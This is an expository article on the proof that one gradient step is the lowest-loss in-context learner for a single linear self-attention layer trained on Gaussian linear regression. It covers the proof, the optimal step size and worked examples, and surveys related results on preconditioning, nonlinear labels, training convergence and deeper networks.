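# The proof that one gradient step is the optimal in-context learner for one layer of linear self-attention

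## How a small transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt

Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. When a transformer with a single layer of simplified attention is trained on random linear regression problems with Gaussian inputs, the weights with the lowest possible training loss make its predictions exactly match those of one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), at Stanford University, proved this in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. The paper was released as a preprint on 7 July 2023 and appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

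Gradient descent is the standard method for fitting a model to data. It computes how the error changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Normally those parameters are the network's weights, which change during training. In the theorem, the network is already trained and its weights are fixed. The gradient step applies to a much smaller linear model, which is fit only to the examples in one prompt.

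### Linear regression as a prompt

A language model's predictions can improve because of examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends on *chien*, which the model follows with *dog*. It is unclear how much the model learns from the prompt in this case, since a model trained on web text has already seen both languages and may only need to recognise a familiar task.

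Regression problems with random answers remove that ambiguity. In the version that Mahankali and colleagues study, each prompt has its own hidden weight vector w, whose d entries come from a standard Gaussian distribution. The prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each input xᵢ is a d-dimensional vector, also standard Gaussian, and each label follows the rule

yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Last comes a query input x without its label, and the network has to predict that label. The next prompt has a fresh w, so memorising old ones is little use. What training can usefully store in the network is a procedure for getting from n pairs and a query to a prediction. The pre-training loss measures how good that procedure is: it is the expected squared error on the query, averaged over random problems.

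A transformer reads its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Here each token stacks an input on top of its label, vᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), so it contains d + 1 numbers. The query token is v = (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown label. This format makes the layer's task easier, because in ordinary text a question and its answer are in different tokens, and a network must first bring them together.

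### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer lets one token gather information from the others. A matrix W_K turns each example token into a "key", a matrix W_V turns it into a "value", and a matrix W_Q turns the gathering token, here v, into a "query vector". The layer then adds up the values, each with a weight aᵢ that depends on how well the key matches the query vector:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ W_V vᵢ

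A standard transformer computes these weights with the softmax function:

aᵢ = exp(W_K vᵢ · W_Q v) / Σⱼ exp(W_K vⱼ · W_Q v)

Linear self-attention drops the exponential and the division and keeps the plain product:

aᵢ = W_K vᵢ · W_Q v

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values, whereas linear weights can be negative and can have any sum. The output of linear attention is also proportional to the query token, so doubling x doubles the prediction. A final set of weights converts the output vector into a single number, the prediction. The network in the theorem has no other parts, so it lacks the feed-forward layers that follow attention in a full transformer.

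### One gradient step, and the best possible predictor

Now put the transformer aside and fit a linear model u to the examples directly. Its summed squared error is

L(u) = ½ Σᵢ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient of that error is Σᵢ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Start from u = 0. The term u·xᵢ vanishes, which leaves a gradient of −Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. A step of size η against the gradient lands on u = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and this model's prediction for the query is

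η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Each example contributes its label, weighted by the inner product of its input and the query. This is linear self-attention with xᵢ as the key, x as the query vector and ηyᵢ as the value.

One gradient step is a crude way to fit a line. Suppose the hidden w is (2, −1), there is no noise, and the prompt contains two examples, the input (1, 0) with label 2 and the input (1, 1) with label 1. The sum Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ is (3, 1), so a step of size ½ gives the estimate (1.5, 0.5). For the query (0, 1), this estimate predicts 0.5, but the right answer is −1. Any other positive step size would also give a positive prediction. The sign is wrong because the two inputs are not orthogonal and the sum does not correct for that.

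Ridge regression does make that allowance. It is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and its solution has a closed form. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y for the column of labels:

û = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

In the same notation, the single gradient step gives ηXᵀy. Both methods compute the sum Xᵀy, but ridge regression multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the inputs in the prompt, while the gradient step multiplies it by a number chosen in advance. In the two-example case, where σ² is zero, the inverse matrix turns (3, 1) back into (2, −1) exactly. With standard Gaussian inputs and many more examples than dimensions, XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix, and the two methods nearly agree.

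No predictor has a lower expected squared error on this task than ridge regression. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard Bayesian reason. The Bayes-optimal prediction, the one with the lowest expected squared error, is the average value of the query's label given the examples. When the hidden weights and the noise are both Gaussian, that average is the ridge prediction with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. The weights here have variance one, so the penalty is σ².

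### Transformers that match known algorithms

The theorem followed about a year of experiments on this task. In August 2022 Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention and 9.5 million parameters on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions. With 20 examples in the prompt, enough for least squares to recover the hidden vector exactly, the transformer's squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02. With 40 examples it fell to 0.0006. Memorisation cannot account for this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of around 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did about as well.

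Large transformers behave like a good regression algorithm on this task, but their low error alone is not enough to tell which algorithm they use. Akyürek and colleagues, including Tengyu Ma, investigated this question in November 2022. They showed by construction that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on a single example, or update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. They then compared trained transformers with textbook methods on eight-dimensional problems. On noiseless data, a 16-layer model's predictions stayed close to those of ordinary least squares. When they added noise, the ridge penalty that best described the model's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one at every noise level they tried.

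Akyürek and colleagues found that networks with eight or more layers matched least squares, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step. However, the fit at one layer was poor in absolute terms. The one-layer networks also had softmax attention and a feed-forward part, so the finding was only a hint about the linear case.

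### Weights that perform a gradient step

In December 2022 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made the hint precise. They dropped the softmax and wrote down explicit weights with which one attention layer performs one gradient step on all the examples at once. For a start from zero, the recipe is short:

- The key and query matrices both copy the input part of a token and blank out the label.
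- The value matrix blanks out the input and copies the label with a minus sign.
- A projection matrix multiplies the result by η/n. (The division by n appears because they average the squared error over the examples instead of summing it.)

The layer adds its output to the query token, changing the token's last entry from 0 to −(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x), which is the negative of the gradient-descent prediction. Other weights give the same output. The weights affect the output only through two matrix products, the key matrix with the query matrix and the projection with the value matrix, so doubling the first product and halving the second leaves the output unchanged.

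Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would find such weights. They trained a single linear self-attention layer from small random weights, on a new batch of 2,048 problems at every step, and repeated the run with five random seeds. Each problem had ten examples in ten dimensions, with Gaussian hidden weights, inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and no label noise. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero, using the step size that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 problems.

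Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained layer with the gradient step on 10,000 further problems, in three ways. In their plots, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, the trained layer's loss falls to the same level as the gradient step's, about 0.2. The second measure, the distance between the two predictions for the same query, falls almost to zero within the 5,000 training steps plotted. The third measure was sensitivity, or how much each prediction changes when the query input changes. Both predictors are linear in the query, so this amounts to comparing the weight vectors they apply to it. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, ends close to 1, and the distance between them falls close to zero.

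For these input distributions, a direct calculation shows that the best single gradient step leaves 49.5% of the label variance unexplained. Least squares would leave none, since ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine w. The trained layer only matched the gradient step, which suggests that the layer's capacity was the constraint.

Two predictors can agree on typical data and still compute different things, so von Oswald and colleagues ran further tests comparing the trained layer with a gradient step. After correcting for the arbitrary scale, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-written ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as each of the originals. When they stretched the inputs beyond the training range, the layer and the gradient step worsened together. They also applied each method repeatedly. Both soon diverged with full updates, but when each update was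 scaled to 0.75 of its size, both lowered the loss steadily and equally over 50 repetitions. The shared failures seem to be the strongest evidence here, because there would be no particular reason for some other good predictor to fail where gradient descent does.

For some random seeds, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly to the gradient-descent level. The layer failed to align with gradient descent when it was trained on a small fixed set of problems instead of newly drawn ones, but it aligned almost perfectly when the set had more than 2,048 problems.

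### What was still missing

A construction shows that a layer can perform a gradient step, and these experiments showed that some training runs end up performing one, but neither shows that a gradient step is the best the layer can do. For ten-dimensional inputs, the layer's prediction depends on 121 adjustable numbers, while one-step gradient descent from zero has only one, η. Many of the other settings make the layer use quantities that the gradient step ignores, such as the squares of the labels or products of the inputs with each other. Training might have missed some combination of these settings with a lower loss. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized in an appendix that gradient descent is optimal for a single layer, and they left noisy labels to later work.

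Two independent papers with related proofs appeared in June 2023, a few weeks before the paper by Mahankali and colleagues. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) first proved a theorem about the lowest-loss weights of a single linear attention layer in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) then proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that an idealised form of training reaches such weights.

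## The theorem, its proof and what "optimal" means

Mahankali and colleagues state their Theorem 1 under these assumptions:

- The example inputs, the query input and the hidden weight vector w are independent and standard Gaussian.
- The label noise is Gaussian with variance σ² > 0.
- The transformer has one layer of linear self-attention with a single head, meaning one set of key, query and value matrices. A vector h then turns the layer's output into a number. There is no feed-forward part (MLP), and the query token gathers information only from the examples, not from itself.
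- The pre-training loss is the exact average over all prompts with n examples, as if the training set were infinite.

Take any weights that minimise this loss. The transformer's prediction for a query x is then exactly that of one gradient step from zero,

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

where the step size η is a positive number that depends only on the data distribution. One set of weights that does this is

W_K = W_Q = diag(1, …, 1, 0), W_V = diag(0, …, 0, η), h = (0, …, 0, 1).

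This is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, up to signs and scaling, with h selecting the last entry of the layer's output.

Many other weights reach the same minimum. For example, rotating the keys and the query vector together does not change their inner products, and the last column of W_Q can be anything because it only multiplies the zero in the query token. The theorem covers all of these weights, and they all compute the same predictor with the same η.

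### The loss as a distance from ridge regression

The weights affect the prediction only through the matrix M = W_KᵀW_Q and the vector a = W_Vᵀh. (Mahankali and colleagues call this vector w, the letter they also use for the hidden regression weights.) In this notation the prediction is

aᵀ G M v, with G = Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ

where v = (x, 0) is the query token and vᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) is an example token. For a given set of examples the prediction is linear in x. The layer therefore computes some weight vector u from the examples and predicts u·x. This u is the effective linear predictor, and the proof is about which u the layer should produce.

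Lemma 1 rewrites the loss as

L = C + E‖u − û‖²

where û is the ridge solution with penalty σ² and C does not depend on the transformer's weights. The reason is that, given the examples and the query, the label has mean û·x. Nothing in the prompt predicts how far the label will fall from that mean, so this deviation adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error. What is left is the average of ((u − û)·x)². Since the query is standard Gaussian and independent of the examples, averaging over x gives the squared distance between u and û.

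The layer cannot produce û; if it could, the proof would end here and the answer would be ridge regression. The matrix G contains everything required for ridge regression, since its blocks are XᵀX, Xᵀy and the sum of the squared labels. But the layer can only multiply G by fixed matrices and vectors, and ridge regression requires inverting XᵀX + σ²I, which is different for every prompt.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, write out what such a layer can compute, and it comes to four terms. Two are linear in the labels, one contains the squared labels, and one contains only the inputs. In one dimension the two linear terms merge, and the effective predictor is

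u = α Σᵢ xᵢ² + β Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ + γ Σᵢ yᵢ²

for three numbers α, β and γ that the weights determine. The ridge solution is Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ xᵢ² + σ²). No choice of the three numbers turns that sum into this quotient.

### Swapping the target

Write z for Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the vector that a gradient step from zero multiplies by η. Lemma 2, the centre of the proof, gives the same loss a second form:

L = C₁ + E‖u − ηz‖²

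The constant is different, and the target is now a gradient step. Since the layer can produce ηz exactly, it can make the second term zero, and the minimizers are exactly the weights that do so.

For the layer, getting as close as possible to û is the same task as getting as close as possible to ηz. Picture û as a lamp hanging over a floor that contains everything the layer can compute, with ηz as the spot directly below the lamp. For any point on the floor, the squared distance to the lamp is the squared height of the lamp plus the squared distance to that spot. The lamp's height is fixed, so minimizing one distance also minimizes the other.

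To show that ηz really is that spot, expand both squares. The two forms of the loss differ by a constant exactly when

E[u·û] = η E[u·z]

for every u that the layer can compute. Mahankali and colleagues put this in terms of gradients. They show that the two forms have the same gradient with respect to a and M at every setting of the weights, which comes down to the same condition. Two symmetries of the data then establish it.

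The labels are symmetric about zero, because flipping the sign of w and of all the noise gives an equally likely prompt with the same inputs and every label negated. This flip changes the sign of û and z but not of Σᵢ xᵢ² or Σᵢ yᵢ². The product of either sum with û or z therefore takes opposite values on the two prompts and averages to zero, as does any product with an odd number of label factors. So the two sums don't help the layer predict the target and can only add error. Lu and colleagues dropped the input-only term from their analysis on an informal symmetry argument and kept the squared labels. In the setting of Theorem 1, neither term remains at the minimum.

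In one dimension the proof is almost done, because only β Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ remains. The best β is the ordinary regression coefficient of û on z, which is E[ûz]/E[z²].

In higher dimensions the remaining part of u is Bz for some fixed matrix B, so the layer could still stretch some directions more than others. Rotational symmetry makes this useless. Rotate all the inputs by the same rotation R. Gaussian inputs are as likely after the rotation as before, and because w has no preferred direction either, the labels keep the same distribution. Both z and û rotate along with the inputs. The averages E[zzᵀ] and E[zûᵀ] must therefore stay the same when R rotates them, whatever R is. A matrix that favoured some direction would change, so both averages are multiples of the identity matrix (Lemma 3). Choosing η as the ratio of the two multiples gives E[zûᵀ] = η E[zzᵀ], and the condition then holds for every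 B (Lemma 4). Taking traces gives the formula in the theorem:

η = E[û·z] / E[z·z]

The layer also matches the gradient step exactly on every prompt, not just on average. Both u and ηz are polynomials in the prompt's entries, and polynomials that agree on almost all Gaussian prompts agree on all prompts, including those unlike anything in training. This is consistent with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that the layer and the gradient step both fail on stretched inputs.

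### The size of the step

Mahankali and colleagues leave η as a ratio of averages, which they estimate from 100,000 sampled prompts in their experiment. For Gaussian data, a closed form for η follows from the theorem in a few lines.

The numerator, E[û·z], equals E[w·z] because the ridge solution û is the mean of w given the examples. Substituting the labels gives z = XᵀXw + Xᵀε, where ε is the vector of noise terms. The noise part averages to zero and XᵀX averages to n times the identity, so the numerator is n E‖w‖² = nd.

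For the denominator, the noise contributes ndσ² to the average of ‖z‖². The rest is the average of ‖XᵀXw‖², which equals the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² summed over all pairs of examples. An example paired with itself contributes d(d + 2) and there are n such pairs. Two different examples contribute d, and there are n(n − 1) of those. The denominator comes to nd(n + d + 1 + σ²), and so

η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²)

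*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* gives a formula for the noiseless case. Its optimal coefficient simplifies to n/(n + d + 1), and its layer also divides the attention output by n, so the effective step is 1/(n + d + 1), which matches the result above with σ² = 0. The result with noise agrees with a theorem by Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, once their general input covariance is set to the identity and the variance of w to one. They analyse a restricted layer, with some weights fixed at zero.

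The optimal step is smaller than 1/n. A step of 1/n would make the estimate right on average, because XᵀX averages n times the identity. With ten dimensions, 20 examples and σ² = 1, the optimal step is 1/32 instead of 1/20, so the average estimate is only 62.5% of the true weight vector. The smaller step biases the estimate but reduces the error on prompts where the inputs happen to be large or to overlap.

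The same averages give the error. Beyond the noise in the query's own label, which no predictor can remove, the expected squared error of a step of size η is

E‖ηz − w‖² = η² E‖z‖² − 2η E[w·z] + d

and at the optimal η this simplifies to d(d + 1 + σ²)/(n + d + 1 + σ²), again in agreement with Wu and colleagues. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Predictor | Error beyond noise | d = 10, n = 20, σ² = 1 |
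|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | d | 10 |
| One gradient step of size 1/n | d(d + 1 + σ²)/n | 6 |
| One gradient step of the optimal size | d(d + 1 + σ²)/(n + d + 1 + σ²) | 3.75 |
| Ordinary least squares (n > d + 1) | σ²d/(n − d − 1) | 1.11 |
| Ridge regression with penalty σ² | at most that of least squares | at most 1.11 |

Compared with always predicting zero, the layer can reduce the error by at most a little over 60%, while ridge regression reduces it by at least 89%. A gradient step would need 96 examples to reach the error of 10/9 that least squares achieves with 20. Label noise accounts for little of this gap, since removing it would only lower the gradient step's error from 3.75 to 3.55, although least squares would then recover w perfectly.

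### Two prompts worked by hand

A one-dimensional case shows where the error comes from. With two examples in each prompt and σ² = 1, the optimal step is 1/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/5.

Suppose both examples have input 1 and label 2. The sum Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ is 4, and the gradient step gives a slope of 4/5 = 0.8. Ridge regression divides the same sum by Σᵢ xᵢ² + 1 = 3 and gives a slope of 1.33.

Now suppose both examples have input 2 and label 4. They lie on the same line through the origin, with slope 2, but the sum is 16. The gradient step gives 3.2, and ridge regression gives 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

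Doubling the inputs quadrupled the gradient step's answer, from far too low to far too high. Ridge regression moved closer to 2, as it should, because larger inputs make the slope easier to distinguish from the noise. Its divisor grows with the inputs in the prompt, while the layer's is always 5, a compromise over all the prompts it might receive. A larger step would have been better for the first prompt and a smaller one for the second, but the layer can't adjust its step to the prompt.

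### Three meanings of "optimal"

The title of the paper calls one gradient step "the optimal in-context learner with one layer of linear self-attention". This optimality is limited to that one layer. The theorem proves that no other weights for the layer have a lower average loss on this distribution of problems. Mahankali and colleagues argue that such limited models are worth studying because a practical language model, however expressive, has to do many tasks at once and may have little capacity to spare for each. That is a reasonable motivation, but the theorem provides no evidence that large models are short of capacity in this way.

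The gradient step does not make the best possible prediction from the examples, as the numbers above show, so it is not optimal in that sense. As n grows, its error and that of ridge regression both shrink towards zero, but the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 + (d + 1)/σ². For ten dimensions and σ² = 1, that limit is 12.

Some papers describe attention layers as nearly Bayes-optimal, which can be confusing. Wu and colleagues do so for the same kind of layer, while stating that its estimator is not the Bayes-optimal one. They show that its error matches the Bayes-optimal error up to a constant factor, provided that the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts and the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. In the isotropic setting, the second condition means that d is at most some constant times σ². They need this condition because the ratio above is at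 most 3 when the noise variance is at least d, but can be arbitrarily large when there is little noise. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) study softmax attention with several heads, which learns a variant of the gradient step. They call the trained model nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor", which still allows a real gap between its error and the Bayes-optimal error.

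Theorem 1 identifies the lowest point of the loss, but "optimal" in this sense does not guarantee that training a transformer will produce the gradient step. The loss is not convex in the layer's weights, so an optimizer could in principle get stuck somewhere else. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* addresses this question with a convergence proof.

Mahankali and colleagues ran one experiment on a trained layer. They trained it with the Adam optimizer for 12,000 steps on ten-dimensional problems with ten examples each, with σ² = 0.5 and inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 instead of from a Gaussian. They took the step size for the comparison gradient step from the theorem's ratio instead of searching for the best one. On inputs at the training scale, the mean squared difference between the layer's outputs and those of the predicted gradient step was about 0.14, compared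 with about 2.6 between the layer's outputs and the true answers. As the inputs grew larger, the layer's distance from the true answers increased much faster than its distance from the gradient step. The trained layer came close to the predicted algorithm but did not match it exactly.

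## How the result changes with the data, the training and the architecture

Theorem 1 assumes Gaussian inputs, but this assumption matters less than the others. The proof uses rotations only to show that two averages are multiples of the identity matrix, which is also true for any input distribution that stays the same when a coordinate changes sign or two coordinates trade places. Uniform inputs between −1 and 1 satisfy this condition, so one gradient step is also optimal for the inputs in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, though with a different step size.

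### Inputs with unequal variances

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with variances 4 and 1. In a long prompt, the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is close to n(4w₁, w₂), and no single step size turns this into (w₁, w₂). Preconditioned gradient descent can, because it multiplies the step by a fixed matrix, which here divides the first coordinate by 4.

In their Theorem 2, Mahankali and colleagues give the inputs a covariance matrix Λ and the hidden weights the inverse covariance Λ⁻¹. Every lowest-loss setting of the layer then predicts

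η Σᵢ yᵢ (Λ⁻¹xᵢ)·x

The proof changes variables by setting xᵢ = Λ^(1/2) uᵢ and w = Λ^(−1/2) w′. Then uᵢ and w′ are standard Gaussian and w·xᵢ equals w′·uᵢ, so Theorem 1 applies to the new variables. The key and query matrices can absorb the conversion, so the layer is as expressive as before. The step size is the same as in Theorem 1.

This choice of covariance for w is a convenient one, since it makes every direction contribute equally to the labels. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* keeps w isotropic and has no label noise. There the optimal layer averages over the examples and multiplies the direction with variance λᵢ by

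1 / ( (n + 1)λᵢ/n + (Σₖ λₖ)/n )

For variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, the two multipliers are 0.204 and 0.625, compared with 0.25 and 1 for the exact inverse. Part of the difference is the overall shrinkage seen in the isotropic case, but the ratio between the multipliers also falls, from 4 to about 3.1. The low-variance direction now contributes less to the labels, so its entry in Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ contains relatively more interference from the other direction, and rescaling by the exact inverse would amplify that interference. As n grows, the multipliers approach those of the exact inverse.

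Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, derive a formula that holds for any pair of covariances and includes both results as special cases. In all of these results, the preconditioner depends on the training distribution and not on the prompt.

### Labels from a nonlinear function

Theorem 3 returns to standard Gaussian inputs, but the labels now come from a random function f, new for each prompt, plus noise. Mahankali and colleagues assume two symmetries:

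- Rotating the input before applying f leaves the distribution of f unchanged.
- The functions f and −f are equally likely.

The target function can be a neural network of any depth and width if the weights in its first and last layers are independent standard Gaussians. Under these assumptions, the optimal layer still predicts η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), as if it were fitting a linear model, though η may differ.

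The proof barely changes. Because the layer's prediction is linear in the query, the best linear predictor given the prompt replaces the ridge solution. The sign symmetry again makes the squared labels and the input-only term useless, and the rotation symmetry again rules out favouring any direction.

The optimal layer learns only the linear part of the target function f. For a given f, let b be the average of f(x)x, which is the weight vector of the best linear approximation to f. The numerator of the step-size ratio is then n E‖b‖², which depends only on the linear part of f. For example, if f is a two-layer network with ReLU units, each unit computes max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The linear term and the even term contribute equally, on average, to the squared label, so the optimal layer leaves half of the mean squared label unexplained even with an unlimited prompt.

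The optimal layer can also learn nothing from the prompt. Suppose y = ‖x‖² plus noise in half of the prompts and y = −‖x‖² plus noise in the other half. Both symmetries hold, and the task is easy, because the sign can be inferred from the labels and ‖x‖² can be computed from the query. But ‖x‖² has no linear part, so b is zero, the best step size is 0, and the optimal layer predicts zero for every query. In ten dimensions its mean squared error is 120 plus the noise variance.

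According to Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 3 suggests that the distribution of the labels affects the learned algorithm less than the distribution of the inputs does. They think this is probably because the architecture prevents the transformer from using more complex structure in the labels. The example supports that explanation. The theorem describes what the layer can express, and it holds even if the layer performs the task poorly.

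### Hidden weights with a non-zero mean

The sign symmetry fails if the hidden weights have a non-zero mean β, so that the regression problems resemble one another. A good predictor would then start from β and use the examples to correct it. Linear attention cannot do this directly because its output is a sum over the examples, so it predicts zero when there are none.

The squared labels, which were useless in Theorem 1, now provide a partial substitute. If β is large, Σᵢ yᵢ² is roughly the same in every prompt, so the layer can multiply it by a fixed vector to approximate β. The approximation varies from prompt to prompt, with a relative variance of about 2/n.

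Zhang and colleagues prove that when the regression weights have a nonzero mean β, no choice of parameters lets linear attention match a block that adds a linear MLP after it at a fixed prompt length. For standard Gaussian inputs and n examples in the prompt, the lowest error of linear attention exceeds the block's by at least 2‖β‖²/(3(n + 1)). With 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples, and regression weights with identity covariance and a mean of 10 in every coordinate, the gap is at least 32.5, while the block's lowest error is 6.9. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as prompts get longer.

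The block's skip connection adds the attention output to the original token, so the query is still available to the MLP. The MLP can supply β·x directly, and attention supplies the correction. Zhang and colleagues prove that every lowest-loss block performs one preconditioned gradient step starting from β instead of zero. Their proof that training converges covers only a model whose sole parameters are the starting point and the preconditioner, not the full block.

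They also trained six-layer GPT-2 models, which use softmax attention, on the same 20-dimensional task. With zero mean, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. With a mean of 10 in every coordinate, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them.

### Whether training finds the minimum

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training converges for noiseless problems with isotropic weights and Gaussian inputs of any covariance. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an infinite supply of prompts. The starting weights must be small and follow a particular pattern, in which every weight that could bring in the squared labels or the input-only term is zero. Those weights stay at zero throughout training. The product of the remaining matrix and single number determines the prediction, and it converges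 to the optimal preconditioner. The paper does not prove convergence from an ordinary random start.

Real training uses a finite set of prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves this case exactly for a simplified layer whose value matrix is fixed to the identity. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights, so training becomes an ordinary least-squares problem and a formula gives the weights at every moment. The weights converge exponentially along each direction in weight space, at a rate that depends on the curvature of the loss.

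With ten-dimensional inputs, 110 weights matter. If there are fewer than 110 training prompts, the loss is flat in some directions, and training without weight decay never moves the weights along them. The layer can then fit its training prompts without learning a procedure that works on new ones. Bai and Huang relate the onset of memorization and generalization to the curvature of the loss. This is consistent with what von Oswald and colleagues observed, that a layer trained on a small fixed set of problems failed to align with gradient descent.

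### Prompts unlike those in training

The convergence paper also gives a formula for the trained layer's predictions on other kinds of prompt. Noisy or nonlinear labels do little harm when training and test prompts are both long, because the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor. Changing only the query's distribution is also harmless if the prompt is long.

When the example inputs are c times larger than in training, the prediction is about c² times the right answer, as in the one-dimensional example above.

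A single linear layer applies the same preconditioner, stored in its weights, to every prompt, so training on varied data does not make it adapt to each prompt's input variances. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* studies prompts in which each coordinate's variance is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow still reaches the global minimum, but even with unlimited training and test prompts, the average prediction is only a third of the right answer.

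GPT-2 models did better in the same paper's experiments. Those trained on a fixed covariance still worked when the variances were random but not too large, and training on random covariances helped further. They were still less accurate than least squares when the test variances were nine times larger than in training. Their error also rose sharply on prompts longer than the training prompts, possibly because training had never updated the position encodings for the extra positions.

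Prompt length causes a different problem for the linear layer. This version of the layer divides by the number of examples, so a longer prompt does not enlarge the step. After training on prompts of 20 examples in ten isotropic dimensions, its average prediction is 20/31, or about 65%, of the right answer. That shrinkage suits 20 examples, but it is fixed in the weights and stays the same however long the test prompt is.

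### Training on the next token

Language models learn to predict each next token in a sequence, not just one label at the end of a prompt. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear attention layer trained this way. The sequences follow the rule xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, drawn at random for each sequence. Each token contains both the current and the previous element, so the layer doesn't have to learn to pair them.

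Gradient flow from a diagonal starting point provably leads to a layer that takes one gradient step, from W = 0, on the squared error of predicting each element from the one before. The proof requires that, for the first element of the sequence, any product of powers of different coordinates averages to zero if at least one coordinate appears to the first power, and that some higher moments are finite. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy this condition.

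The trained layer can predict poorly. If the first element is Gaussian, each predicted coordinate is on average only a fifth of its true value, even after training on long sequences. Multiplying by W never changes a coordinate's magnitude, and the ideal step size for a coordinate is one over its squared magnitude. This ideal differs between sequences, but the trained layer uses one step size for all of them. Large coordinates have the most influence on the squared error, which lowers that step size. If the first element instead has a single non-zero coordinate of known magnitude, the layer predicts correctly in the limit of long sequences.

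The condition also affects which algorithm the model learns. Zheng and colleagues prove that training does not end at plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with a vector of ones. In simulations, the weight matrices became dense with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a form of preconditioning.

### More than one layer

Several layers can take several steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* shows by construction that L linear attention layers can perform L preconditioned gradient steps. Its results about the loss are weaker for deep networks than for one layer:

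| Layers | Restriction on the weights | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Each layer can only take a preconditioned step, with a symmetric preconditioner | Isotropic | A global minimizer takes two steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate |
| Any number | Each layer can only take a preconditioned step | Covariance Λ for inputs, Λ⁻¹ for weights | Steps preconditioned by multiples of Λ⁻¹ include points with gradient arbitrarily close to zero |
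| Any number | Each layer can also transform the inputs | Same | The same guarantee for a generalised form of GD++ |

A critical point, where the gradient is zero, may be a saddle point rather than a minimum, and the paper includes a proof that the loss can have several critical points. The proofs therefore don't show that the gradient-based solution is the best one for deep networks.

Von Oswald and colleagues found an algorithm they call GD++ in trained multi-layer networks. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If the average squared input is 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shrinkage coefficient of 0.3 reduces these values to about 0.45 and 0.36. The next gradient step works better because the two values are much closer.

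In experiments, three-layer networks trained on five-dimensional problems under the restrictions in the last two rows converged to the predicted weight patterns with a loss close to zero, which suggests that the critical points are good solutions. These networks were still linear, and many of their weights were held at zero.

Other results suggest that multi-layer models can use methods other than simple gradient steps. Zheng and colleagues cite work suggesting that deep attention models can perform higher-order methods such as Newton's, which uses the curvature of the loss to converge in fewer steps. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) constructs a two-layer linear attention network that approximates the exact least-squares line in one dimension. The network uses layer normalization, a standard transformer component that rescales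 each token, to do the division that linear attention cannot do. In one experiment, a network trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights mainly used this construction. However, it was trained to match the least-squares prediction itself, which makes that solution easier to find.

### Attention with a nonlinearity

The closest nonlinear counterpart of Theorem 1 uses ReLU in place of the softmax. For isotropic Gaussian data, and with one row of weights fixed at zero, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* identifies a global minimizer whose weights have the same form as in the linear case. However, the prediction uses only the examples whose inner product with the query has one particular sign, so it is no longer a gradient step on a linear model.

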